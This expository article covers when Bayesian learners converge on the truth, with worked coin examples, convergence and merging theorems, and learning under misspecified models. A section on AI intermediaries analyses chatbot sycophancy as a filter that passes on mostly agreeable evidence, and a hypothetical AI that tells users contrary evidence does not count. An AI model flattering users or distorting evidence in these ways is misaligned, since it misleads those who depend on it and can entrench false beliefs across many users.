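# When AI-mediated belief updating can fail to converge on the truth

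## What it means for beliefs to converge, and where AI comes in

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs when evidence arrives. A person gives each possibility a probability, and new evidence raises some of these probabilities and lowers others by a fixed formula. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 paper contains some of the core ideas. Statisticians, economists and philosophers now use it as a model of ideal learning. Much of its appeal is that, under certain conditions, people who start with very different opinions and see enough of the same evidence end up, in the long run, close to the truth and to one another. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, describes convergentism, a tradition that judges methods of inference by their ability to reach the truth across a range of possible situations, and traces it to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce.

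Most of the long-run results concern a learner who looks at the evidence directly. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a drug is safe sees an answer and perhaps a few links, but seldom the trials. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few systems such questions, a flaw in how those systems select or interpret evidence affects everyone who asks, and more evidence may not correct it. Whether AI could lead a whole society to settle on an error depends on which conditions for convergence it disturbs.

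### One coin and two hypotheses

A learner holds a coin that is either a "heads-coin", which lands heads with probability 0.6, or a "tails-coin", which lands heads with probability 0.4. The probability the learner gives to each hypothesis before any flip is the prior, and the probability after seeing some flips is the posterior. The likelihood connects them. It is the probability a hypothesis gives to the evidence, so a head has likelihood 0.6 under the heads-coin and 0.4 under the tails-coin. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other:

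posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under the heads-coin ÷ likelihood under the tails-coin)

Each head multiplies the odds for the heads-coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each tail multiplies them by two thirds, so a head and a tail cancel and only the surplus counts. From even odds, six heads and four tails bring the odds to 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. Sixty heads and forty tails bring them to 1.5²⁰, about 3,325 to 1. The same hundred flips would take a sceptic who started at 1% for the heads-coin to 97%. Liang (2022) works through the general form of this set-up in the graduate lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, and proves that the learner becomes certain of the right coin with probability one, from any prior strictly between zero and one.

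How fast this happens depends on how different the hypotheses are. In logarithms, each head adds 0.405 to the log-odds and each tail takes 0.405 away, so if the heads-coin is the true one the average gain is 0.081 per flip. That number is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the tails-coin from the truth: the average log-likelihood per observation that a hypothesis loses against the true process. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p, and a hypothesis that puts it at q, the formula is

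D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. At 0.081 per flip, going from 1% to 99% takes about 113 flips. If the two possible coins had chances of 0.51 and 0.49 instead, the divergence would drop to 0.0008 and the same journey would take around 11,500. The long run may simply be too long to matter, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* associates with Keynes.

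Even unlimited flips do not always lead a learner to the truth. The support of a prior is, roughly, the set of hypotheses it leaves open. With a continuum of hypotheses, a value belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. A dogmatic prior gives some possibilities zero probability, and no number of flips can raise it, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Learning can also fail when the learner has a misspecified model, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes how the evidence is really produced, even though all of them are open. Suppose the learner considers only the heads-coin and the tails-coin, but the coin's true chance of heads is 0.55. Both hypotheses are wrong, but the learner grows ever more certain of the heads-coin because its divergence from the truth is smaller (0.005, against 0.046 for the tails-coin).

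### Truth, merging and consensus

People mean different things when they say that beliefs "converge". Convergence to the truth means that a learner's probability for the true hypothesis tends to one as evidence grows. Merging of opinions means that learners with different priors come to assign nearly the same probabilities to future events. Consensus means that all members of a group hold the same belief, whether true or false.

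People's forecasts can merge without their beliefs converging on the truth. Ruth and Karl disagree about whether a coin is the heads-coin or the tails-coin, and also about whether a mint in Leeds or a mint in York struck it, which has no bearing on how it lands. After a thousand flips, they forecast the next thousand almost identically. But Ruth still gives Leeds a probability of 90% and Karl still gives it 10%, and neither will ever find out from the flips who is right. Any given result is as likely if the coin came from Leeds as if it came from York, and updating preserves the ratio between the probabilities of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this feature as the essence of the updating rule. The mint question lacks identification, the property that different hypotheses predict different long-run evidence.

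People can agree on a false claim even if their forecasts never merge. Suppose Ruth is certain from the outset that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and Karl is certain that the probability is 0.9, when it is actually 0.4. Both wrongly believe that the coin favours heads. Because neither doubts their own figure, Ruth continues to expect six heads in ten tosses and Karl continues to expect nine.

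Convergence to the truth is harder to separate from the other kinds of convergence. One person can reach the truth while others do not. But if everyone in a group converges on the same true hypothesis out of a finite list, their probabilities for it all approach one, so they also come to agree with each other and about future flips. With a continuum of hypotheses, people who converge on the truth can still disagree about the future. Suppose the coin is exactly fair. Ruth spreads her prior evenly over every bias from 0 to 1, while Karl puts half of his on exactly 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly. As the flips accumulate, both concentrate their probability ever more tightly around 0.5. Yet Karl's probability that the share of heads will be exactly one half in the limit climbs towards one, while Ruth's stays at zero. Liang uses the same event to distinguish learning a coin's bias from agreeing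 about its future, and the classic merging theorem excludes Ruth and Karl's case by requiring that learners agree from the start on which events have probability zero.

A group can also reach agreement without using everything its members know. In essence, one of Liang's examples involves two fair coins. Ruth sees one, Karl sees the other, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, and hearing the other's estimate changes neither, however often they repeat it. Had they told each other what they saw, both would know the answer for certain. People who pass on an AI's verdicts without the evidence behind them are in a similar position.

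### What an AI intermediary can change

The coin example makes it easy to calculate how much damage an AI could do when it relays the flips to people. Suppose the true coin is now the tails-coin, and 100 flips give 40 heads and 60 tails. Anyone who starts at even odds and sees every flip ends at odds of 3,325 to 1 in favor of the tails-coin.

An AI can change which evidence reaches a person. Suppose it passes on every head but only half of the tails. The person hears of 40 real heads and 30 real tails, and ends up favouring the wrong coin by about 58 to 1. Someone who knew about the filter could correct for it, and the same 70 reports would then favour the tails-coin by roughly 200 to 1. So the harm depends on people not knowing about the filter, or forgetting about it. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give answers that support what the user has said, can act as this kind of filter, so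 that a user who already leans towards heads hears mostly about heads.

An AI can also change how a person interprets the evidence. Suppose it tells the person that tails come from careless tosses and are not evidence. The person now sees all 100 flips, but multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each head and leaves them unchanged for each tail. The odds for the wrong coin reach 11 million to 1, and no further flips could lower them. The likelihoods and categories a person uses to interpret evidence are their interpretive frame, and the frame is fixed when no evidence can change it. A fixed frame is hard for the person using it to notice, because their arithmetic may be correct at every update.

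Reports that look independent may also share a source. If ten websites each report a head from a separate flip, a reader who starts at even odds should move to 98% for the heads-coin. If all ten copied one AI summary of a single flip, the reader should move only to 60%. A feedback loop, in which an AI learns from beliefs that its own earlier output helped to form, creates the same problem for the AI, which takes in the ten websites as new data and counts its own summary again. Sycophancy also leads to double counting, because a user who takes the chatbot's agreement for a second opinion has counted their own opinion twice.

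This matters more when many people rely on one source. A truth arbiter is a person, institution, procedure or AI system whose verdicts on factual claims others adopt. Courts and encyclopedias filled this role long before chatbots. Under what philosophers call a deference principle, someone who learns that an expert gives a claim probability x should give it x too. Deference is often sensible. If an arbiter is right nine times in ten, on true and false claims alike, its verdict should shift the odds by a factor of nine, far more than any single flip. But when the arbiter is wrong, everyone who defers to it is wrong too, and they won't discover the mistake by comparing answers with each other.

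Lock-in is a state in which a belief is dominant and contrary evidence no longer shifts it. A strong belief isn't locked in if evidence can still change it. The learner at 3,325 to 1 would return to even odds after a surplus of twenty flips the other way, but the person who discounts every tail would hold the same belief after a million tails. When most of a society discounts tails this way, the belief is locked in. A society can also be locked into a true belief, but it could no longer notice if that belief were wrong.

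### How many people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026. These totals include people who only want help with code or a picture. In the survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, and 57% had seen AI-generated answers in search engines. Three quarters of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. More people named speed and ease as a reason for using AI (64%) than more reliable information (21%). The survey, which underlies the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covered nine countries, most of them rich, so the figures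 may not hold elsewhere.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem shows only what follows from its assumptions. For example, a learner who sees independent flips of one of two known coins will provably identify the right one, but that doesn't show whether what a chatbot user reads resembles independent flips. Simulations have the same limitation and are less general, because they show only what a given set of rules produces at the chosen settings.

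Experiments that randomly assign some people to talk with an AI and others to do something else can show whether talking with the AI changed people's beliefs. These studies usually track people for only minutes or weeks, while lock-in would take years and involve people influencing one another. Tests of AI models are quicker and easier to repeat, but their results apply to particular models under test conditions, and the next version may behave differently.

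Records of systems in use show what happens at full scale, but they don't isolate the causes. For example, people who trust AI answers are presumably more likely to ask for them, so the 75% trust figure that Simon reports doesn't establish whether using AI increases trust or the reverse. Historical cases can show that a society can hold on to an error for a long time without AI, but they are a skewed sample because historians can list only the errors that someone eventually discovered. Forecasts are evidence of what informed people expect, but it is hard to say how much weight those expectations deserve on a question with no precedent.

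## Theorems on when Bayesian learners reach the truth, and the priors that stop them

The result that a learner becomes certain of the right coin extends to longer lists of hypotheses. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a general version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Take a finite list of hypotheses H₁, …, Hₖ, each with a positive prior. Suppose that under each hypothesis the observations x₁, x₂, … are independent draws from one distribution, and that no two hypotheses share a distribution. Then, for any threshold α below one and whichever hypothesis Hᵢ is true,

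P( P(Hᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ) > α | Hᵢ ) → 1 as n grows.

This means the learner will almost certainly become nearly certain of the truth. The proof repeats the coin calculation for each rival. By the law of large numbers, the average gain per observation in the truth's log-odds against a rival tends to the rival's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which is positive. Each rival's probability therefore tends to zero, and because there are finitely many rivals, so does their combined probability.

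### Lévy's and Doob's theorems

Savage's result needs a short list of hypotheses and repeatable observations. An older theorem by the French mathematician Paul Lévy needs neither. A learner watches an endless sequence of heads and tails, ω, and estimates some quantity f(ω) that depends on the whole sequence, such as the long-run share of heads. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, states Lévy's upward theorem of 1937 as follows. If f has a finite expected size, then

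E[ f | first n tosses ](ω) → f(ω)

for every ω outside a set to which the learner's prior gives probability zero. So the learner's best estimate tends to the correct value.

Now let f equal 1 when a hypothesis H is true and 0 when it is false. The expected value of f is then just the probability of H, and the result is the one that philosophers usually credit to the American mathematician Joseph Doob. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, write it as

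P{ ω : P(H | first n tosses) → 1 if H is true and → 0 if H is false } = 1.

The tosses need not be independent, and H can be any hypothesis whose truth the endless sequence would settle. If the sequence would not settle it, the posterior still approaches some value, but possibly one between zero and one, such as Ruth's 90% for the mint in Leeds. For somebody who learns about a drug only from a chatbot, the sequence consists of the chatbot's answers. Doob's theorem does not guarantee that this person will learn whether the drug is safe unless the answers would differ in the long run depending on whether it is.

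Both theorems rest on the fact that Bayesians cannot expect to change their minds in a particular direction. If Ruth gives the heads-coin a probability of 60%, she gives the next flip a 52% chance of landing heads. A head would raise her probability for the heads-coin to 69.2% and a tail would lower it to 50%, so its expected value after the flip is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, the same as before. A sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one is called a martingale. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, compares it to a gambler's funds in a series of fair games.

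A betting argument shows why a martingale of this kind converges. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if H is true, and its price always equals Ruth's current probability for H. A trader buys a ticket whenever the price falls to 40p or below and sells it when the price reaches 60p or above. Each completed swing earns at least 20p, and a ticket left unsold at the end loses at most 40p. But Ruth regards every trade as fair, so she calculates an expected profit of zero. The expected number of swings is therefore at most two, however long trading lasts, and she must assign a probability of zero to the price swinging forever. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, so her probability approaches some limit.

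That limit is one if H is true and zero if H is false, because any hypothesis that the whole sequence settles is nearly equivalent to one that finitely many tosses settle. For any ε > 0, there is a claim A about the first m tosses, for some m, such that Ruth gives a probability below ε to A and H differing in truth value. After m tosses she knows whether A is true, so if ε is small, she is usually almost sure whether H is true. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, her probability for H must converge to the correct value.

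The phrase "with probability one" refers to the learner's own probability. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three. This person is also certain of converging to the truth, but will do so only if the coin has that bias. Zaffora Blando therefore takes Lévy's theorem to show that coherent Bayesians cannot be sceptics about their own ability to learn from experience, though nobody else has to share their confidence.

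This distinction makes no difference with Savage's finite list. Every hypothesis has a positive prior, so if the learner had a positive chance of failing under any one of them, their overall chance of failing would also be positive. With a continuum of hypotheses, a learner can give probability zero to the whole set under which they would fail, even though one of those hypotheses may be true.

### When two learners come to agree

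In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem on merging of opinions. Let P be Karl's probabilities for events in an endless sequence of tosses and Q be Ruth's. Measure the distance between them after t tosses by their largest disagreement about any event E, including events that concern the infinite future:

d(t) = sup over E of | P(E | first t tosses) − Q(E | first t tosses) |.

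Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Under that condition, d(t) tends to zero with Q-probability one. If Karl gives positive probability to every event that Ruth does, Ruth can be certain that Karl's forecasts will approach hers. If they agree on which events have probability zero, the condition holds in both directions, and both expect to agree eventually. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, add a second interpretation, in which Q is the process that actually produces the evidence. A learner whose prior rules out nothing that could happen under that process will eventually forecast accurately.

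Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. Suppose Karl gives some event E probability zero and Ruth gives it 30%. No evidence will raise Karl's probability, but Ruth gives a 30% chance to a future in which E is true and, by Doob's theorem, her probability for it rises to one. In that future the distance between their beliefs approaches its maximum. Pomatto and colleagues prove that merging requires absolute continuity whenever P gives every finite run of tosses a positive probability.

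The condition can hold in only one direction. In the earlier fair-coin example, Ruth spread her prior evenly over every bias, while Karl put half of his on exactly 0.5. Ruth gives probability zero to every event that Karl gives probability zero, so she is certain that they will end up agreeing. But she also gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, and Karl doesn't. He therefore gives lasting disagreement a 50% chance, and because the coin is fair, the disagreement does last.

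In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), the economists Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico asked how often two priors are compatible in this sense. They supposed that two priors over infinite sequences of zeros and ones are picked at random, and they defined "at random" broadly. They proved that, with probability one, some set of sequences is certain under one prior and impossible under the other. Learners with these priors will not come to agree even about the next digit.

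People's priors aren't drawn at random, so this result doesn't tell us how often real people fail to agree. It suggests that long-run agreement depends on something the learners shared before the evidence arrived. A widely used AI could supply that shared starting point, but forecasts can merge just as well from a mistaken starting point as from a correct one. Even when forecasts merge, learners who are unsure what the signals mean can still disagree about the underlying hypothesis.

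### A prior of zero

The simplest way to block convergence is a dogmatic prior, which gives the truth zero probability. A small positive prior only delays convergence. Suppose the heads-coin is the true one and Ruth initially gives it one chance in a million. Each surplus head multiplies her odds by 1.5, so she needs a surplus of about 34 heads to reach even odds, since 1.5³⁴ is close to a million. The heads-coin produces one surplus head for every five flips on average, so this takes about 170 flips. If she had started at one in a billion, she would have needed about 256 flips, only some 85 more.

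Karl starts at zero, and is still there after 170 million flips.

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended assigning probabilities of zero or one only to statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of perhaps one in a million, because someone who started at zero would stay there even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

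A tiny prior and a zero prior are hard to tell apart until a lot of evidence has come in. Ten heads in a row would raise Ruth's probability only from one in a million to about 58 in a million, so an observer might mistake her for a dogmatist.

Nobody can obey Cromwell's rule for every hypothesis. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of heads and tails, and as Huttegger points out, a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. (At most ten sequences can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on.) A learner with a misspecified model also gives the truth zero probability, though unintentionally, and Berk's theorem describes where its posterior concentrates.

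### When an open mind is not enough

With a continuum of hypotheses, the natural replacement for Cromwell's rule is full support, which means giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis. Statisticians call a prior *consistent* at a hypothesis if, were that hypothesis true, the posterior would concentrate around it with probability one. Whether full support makes a prior consistent at every hypothesis depends on how many results each observation can have. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when an observation has finitely many possible results, as with coins and dice, a prior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in its support, so full support is enough.

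When an observation can have infinitely many results, full support does not guarantee that the learner reaches the truth. Belot recounts Freedman's theorem, from the same paper, that for any two hypotheses θ₀ and θ₁, some prior has θ₀ in its support but makes the learner ever more confident in θ₁ when θ₀ is true.

In an invented example, a biologist catches insects in a forest with infinitely many species, numbered from most common to rarest. Half of the biologist's prior goes to a wrong hypothesis, θ₁, which gives every species some chance but makes the rare ones too rare. The other half is spread over hypotheses h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. Under h₁₀₀, for example, the first hundred species occur in the right proportions and no others exist. These hypotheses get arbitrarily close to the truth as their lists lengthen, so the truth is in the support of the prior. But the probability of each one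 drops to zero when the biologist catches an insect that isn't on its list. Only hypotheses with long lists survive, and if the biologist gave those small enough priors, θ₁ stays more probable than all of them. The biologist then becomes certain of θ₁, provided that rare species keep turning up fast enough.

Freedman showed in 1965 that failures like this are typical in a topological sense. A set is nowhere dense if every neighbourhood contains a smaller neighbourhood that misses the set. A countable union of such sets is *meagre*. Mathematicians often treat meagre sets as negligible, and they call a property typical if it fails only on a meagre set. When observations have infinitely many possible results, the typical prior has full support but is consistent only at a meagre set of hypotheses. Priors that are consistent at every hypothesis exist for this problem, but a learner has to choose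 one deliberately.

In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed that a Bayesian learner can fail at a more familiar task, estimating a quantity from repeated noisy measurements. The learner knows that the errors are symmetric around zero but doesn't know the shape of their distribution, so it has to estimate a whole curve as well as a number. With priors of a kind that statisticians use, and for some error distributions, the posterior kept concentrating near wrong values however many measurements came in, although the median of the measurements would have converged to the right one.

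According to Belot, statisticians' rule of thumb from such cases is that full support is usually enough for a learner to reach the truth when the hypotheses can be described with finitely many parameters, but usually not when they require infinitely many. Known sufficient conditions for the infinite case include identification and a prior that spreads its probability more evenly than full support requires.

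### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot argues that Bayesian theory requires a kind of pride. In his example, a learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning it repeats one block of digits forever. Any finite run of digits is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a prior open-minded about the question if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuation would bring the probability that the sequence is periodic to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

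One such prior puts half its weight on a fair coin and spreads the other half over a list of all periodic sequences. If the digits follow one of the listed sequences, each new digit halves the fair coin's weight relative to that sequence's, so "periodic" eventually becomes more probable. If the digits then keep breaking whichever pattern is most probable, the fair coin becomes more probable again. An adversary who chose the digits could make this learner alternate between the two hypotheses forever.

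The sequences on which the learner never settles are typical, in the sense that the remaining sequences form a meagre set. A set of sequences is meagre exactly when, in a game where two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits, the second player has a strategy that always keeps the finished sequence out of the set. Here the second player can use each turn to push the learner's probability above one half and then below it again, so the learner never settles, whatever the first player does.

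By Doob's theorem, however, the learner assigns these failures a total probability of zero. Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain of solving the problem even when they can see how hard it is. He doesn't fault them for the failures themselves, because any method that never settles permanently on an answer from finite evidence would fail on a similar scale.

Huttegger answers that being open-minded about one question always means being closed-minded about others, and that being closed-minded is often reasonable. Suppose a learner gives positive probability to every rational bias of a coin, including zero and one, and none to irrational biases. After seeing just one head and one tail, the learner is certain that the infinite sequence of tosses will never settle into all heads or all tails, yet nothing seems wrong with the prior.

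Huttegger's main reply is that finite evidence can never show whether the learner is facing a sequence on which it fails or one on which it succeeds. If the prior has full support, then for any sequence on which the learner fails and any number n, there is another sequence with the same first n digits on which the learner succeeds, and vice versa. Huttegger therefore proposes a framework, based on work by Andrey Kolmogorov, in which the failures disappear because two events count as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero.

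The learner's prior still decides what has probability zero, and Huttegger grants that people with different priors will discard different sets. So the proposal gives an outsider no new reason to trust a particular learner. But it does distinguish Belot's failures from a dogmatist's, because Karl's refusal to consider the heads-coin distorts his forecasts from the first flip, while Belot's learner goes wrong only in a limit that nobody reaches.

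Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue against using topology to judge modesty. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the running share of heads never settles and keeps returning arbitrarily close to both zero and one. A learner required to give every meagre set probability zero would therefore have to be certain, before the first toss, that the share of heads will swing like this forever, which is hardly modest. They would instead judge modesty by whether people with rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their dispute.

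Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, accept that such a demand would be absurd. Even a weaker rule, against giving probability one to any meagre set, would forbid people to believe that a coin is fair. But they argue that Belot never made such demands, and asks only that a rational person be *allowed*, in some circumstances, to give a typical failure some positive probability. This is a much weaker demand, but standard Bayesian theory still does not meet it.

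### What it costs to allow for failure

The refusal depends on an assumption called countable additivity. Finite additivity means that, for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to an infinite list of events. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought the extension too strict, because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Under countable additivity, the tickets' chances would have to sum to 1, but infinitely many equal chances sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive.

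Elga (2016) points out in *Bayesian Humility* that Belot's argument does not apply to Bayesians who drop this assumption. They can give positive probability, even probability one, to never reaching the truth. Nielsen and Stewart extend this reply by proving that uncountably many finitely additive priors give positive probability to every one of their own typical failures. For any familiar prior, some of these priors agree with it on all claims about finitely many tosses.

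Gong and colleagues think the drawbacks of this kind of modesty outweigh its benefits. They call a sequence *deceptive* for a hypothesis if the learner's posterior converges to certainty in the wrong answer. This is worse than never settling on an answer, because being certain of a falsehood feels the same as being certain of a truth.

Ordinary Bayesians can be deceived too. Suppose Ruth spreads her prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin, and the coin lands tails on every toss. After 1,000 tails, she gives heads on the next toss a chance of only 1 in 1,002. Yet she is still certain that a head will eventually come up, and she stays certain however many tails she sees. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a learner who gives every finite run of outcomes some positive probability, but starts out certain of a hypothesis that could be false, will stay certain of it on every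 sequence that makes it false. If the learner's probabilities are countably additive, though, she gives probability zero to being deceived.

Without countable additivity, a Bayesian learner can give positive probability to its own failure to converge on the truth. In Elga's example, the hypothesis is that a coin's share of heads tends to 0.9, and the learner gives probability one to ending up certain of the wrong answer. In the version by Cisewski and colleagues, as Gong and colleagues describe it, the learner stays at 50% whatever happens, so it isn't misled.

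One of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions concerns the hypothesis H that the share of heads swings forever between near zero and near one. A learner mixes two opinions in equal parts. The first is an ordinary prior that gives H probability zero. The second gives H probability one, and gives probability one to the first n digits of a particular sequence for every n, but gives probability zero to that sequence as a whole. Only finite additivity allows this combination. The learner therefore starts at 50% for H. Once the digits depart from the special sequence, the second opinion loses all its weight, and the posterior for H falls to zero and stays there, even if H is true.

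The learner is certain that this departure will come, but not that it will come by any particular toss. So someone who would pay 50p today for a ticket on H is also certain that they will eventually think it worthless. Gong and colleagues conclude that admitting in advance that deception is possible makes no practical difference, because a learner who becomes certain acts on that certainty whether or not it is correct.

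Pomatto and colleagues identify another problem, which matters to anyone who wants to check a truth arbiter. Suppose a tester wants to fail forecasters who know nothing while passing those who honestly report what they know. If forecasters may announce any finitely additive opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, an ignorant one can randomise among opinions and be almost as sure of passing as an informed one, whatever the data. If they may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, some test can catch the ignorant. Countable additivity, the assumption that forces Bayesians to be confident in themselves, guarantees that an opinion meets this condition, though some opinions that are not countably additive meet it too.

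### Which questions are affected

Zaffora Blando asks how far Belot's problem extends, setting aside whether topology should matter. The answer depends on the logical complexity of what the learner wants to know. The table gives the results for learners whose priors don't rule out any finite run of observations.

| What could settle the question | Example | Where the learner reaches the truth |
|---|---|---|
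| A fixed number of observations | Did the first 100 patients recover? | On every sequence |
| A finite record, but only if the answer is yes (or only if it is no) | Will a head ever come up? | On typical sequences |
| Only the endless sequence, with evidence confirming or refuting the claim at best in the limit | Do heads stop coming up after some point? | For some questions of this kind, only on a meagre set |

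The first row also covers quantities that a learner can measure ever more precisely, such as a temperature learned digit by digit. Ruth's endless run of tails belongs in the second row because it is the only sequence on which she goes wrong about whether a head will ever come up. The result in the third row holds for every prior whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision. For each such prior, Zaffora Blando constructs a question on which success is atypical, and the same construction is possible at every higher level of complexity.

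Zaffora Blando also identifies data sequences that guarantee the learner will reach the truth on large classes of questions. These sequences are random in the sense that they pass every test on a certain list, where the learner's prior assigns probability one to passing each test. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) develop this approach for reasoners with limited computing power, whom they regard as more realistic than the ideal Bayesian. The approach describes the evidence from which such a reasoner can learn, rather than showing only that failure has probability zero.

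Belot's problem does not arise for questions that a fixed number of observations would settle, such as a drug's effect on a given group of patients. A learner who sees those observations and has ruled none of them out in advance will get the answer right.

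## Theorems on learning with a wrong model

The guarantees of Savage, Doob and Freedman apply only to learners whose models allow for the truth in some sense, and people's models often don't. A doctor may weigh two explanations for a rash when the cause is a third, and an economist may fit a straight line to a curved relationship. These learners have misspecified models, as did the one who considered only the heads-coin and the tails-coin when the true chance of heads was 0.55.

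### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that such a learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version with a rate. Take any closed set C of hypotheses that contains none of the best-fitting ones, and let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest divergence overall. After n independent observations, the posterior probability of C is at most roughly

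constant × e^(−ρn).

This version assumes that the hypotheses form a closed and bounded set, that their likelihoods vary continuously and stay comparable to the true ones, and that the prior density stays above some positive level throughout the set. The proof again uses the law of large numbers, which implies that one hypothesis's average gain in log-odds over another tends to the difference between their divergences. Doob's theorem does not cover this case, because the learner gives the true process probability zero.

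Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but Ruth allows only 0.3 and 0.8. The divergences are

D(0.3) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192

D(0.8) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

so the log-odds for 0.8 rise by about 0.087 per toss on average. If Ruth starts at even odds and 100 tosses give 60 heads, she ends at about 6,200 to 1 in favour of 0.8. After 200 tosses in the same proportion, she is at 39 million to 1.

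Ruth now expects 80 heads in every hundred tosses, but she keeps getting about 60 and becomes more confident in 0.8 each time. If 0.8 were right, a hundred tosses would give 60 heads or fewer less than once in 200,000 attempts. Her confidence still grows because Bayes' rule only compares her hypotheses with each other, and 0.3 fits the results even worse. To notice the problem, she would have to check whether either hypothesis fits the results, and updating doesn't include that check.

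The hypothesis with the smallest divergence can be numerically further from the truth than another hypothesis. If a coin's true chance of heads is 0.9 and the learner considers only 0.8 and 0.99, then 0.99 is nearer, but the posterior converges on 0.8, which has a divergence of 0.037 against 0.144. Each tail multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by 20, because the chance of tails is 0.2 under that hypothesis and 0.01 under the other.

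### When two false hypotheses tie

Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo credit to him, the coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as possible probabilities of heads. Both have a divergence of about 0.144 from the true distribution. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. Whatever the prior, the walk eventually passes any level in either direction and keeps crossing zero.

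This learner is nearly certain of a false hypothesis most of the time, and occasionally switches to the other, which is also false. The surplus of heads or tails typically grows like the square root of the number of tosses, and a surplus of six is enough to give odds of 729 to 1. Starting from even odds, the learner has a 62% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of the hypotheses after 100 tosses, and a 96% chance after 10,000.

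Suppose Ruth and Karl both allow only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability that a fair coin lands heads. If they watch the same tosses, they will usually be sure of the same wrong value at the same time. If they watch two different fair coins, about half the time one will be sure of 0.25 and the other of 0.75, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

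A false model can still give the right answer to a particular question. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's theorem to models with infinitely many parameters and applied it to fitting curves. Suppose a researcher estimates how blood pressure depends on the dose of a drug and assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve. The errors have some other shape, but they average zero at every dose. Under fairly general conditions, the researcher still recovers the right curve. The bell-curve assumption makes the likelihood depend on the squared distances between the measurements and the fitted curve, and the curve of true averages minimizes the expected squared distance whatever shape the errors have. The researcher could still badly misjudge how often a patient has an extreme reading, because that depends on the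 shape of the errors, which the model gets wrong.

Ruth's coin shows the same thing. If she only wants to know which side the coin favours, 0.8 gives the right answer. But suppose someone offers her a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Ruth buys it because she expects to gain 10p, but on average she loses 10p per ticket. If she had believed 0.3, the hypothesis that fits worse, she would have refused. *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* (Massari and Newton, 2020) makes the general point that Bayes' rule might not lead a learner to the hypothesis whose actions have the highest payoff, even among the hypotheses the learner considers.

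### When beliefs decide which evidence comes in

Ruth's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands. But a person's beliefs often affect what they do, and therefore what they see.

Suppose Karl has migraines. An advisor recommends treatment A and tells him that treatment B works ten percentage points less often. Karl doesn't know how well A works, but he takes the ten-point gap for granted. In truth, A prevents his migraines in 50% of months and B would prevent them in 70%. After years on A, Karl correctly estimates its success rate at 50% and therefore assumes B's is 40%. Everything he has seen fits his beliefs, and he has no reason to try B. Even if a shortage forced him onto B for a while, its good results would raise his estimates for both treatments equally, and he would go back to A.

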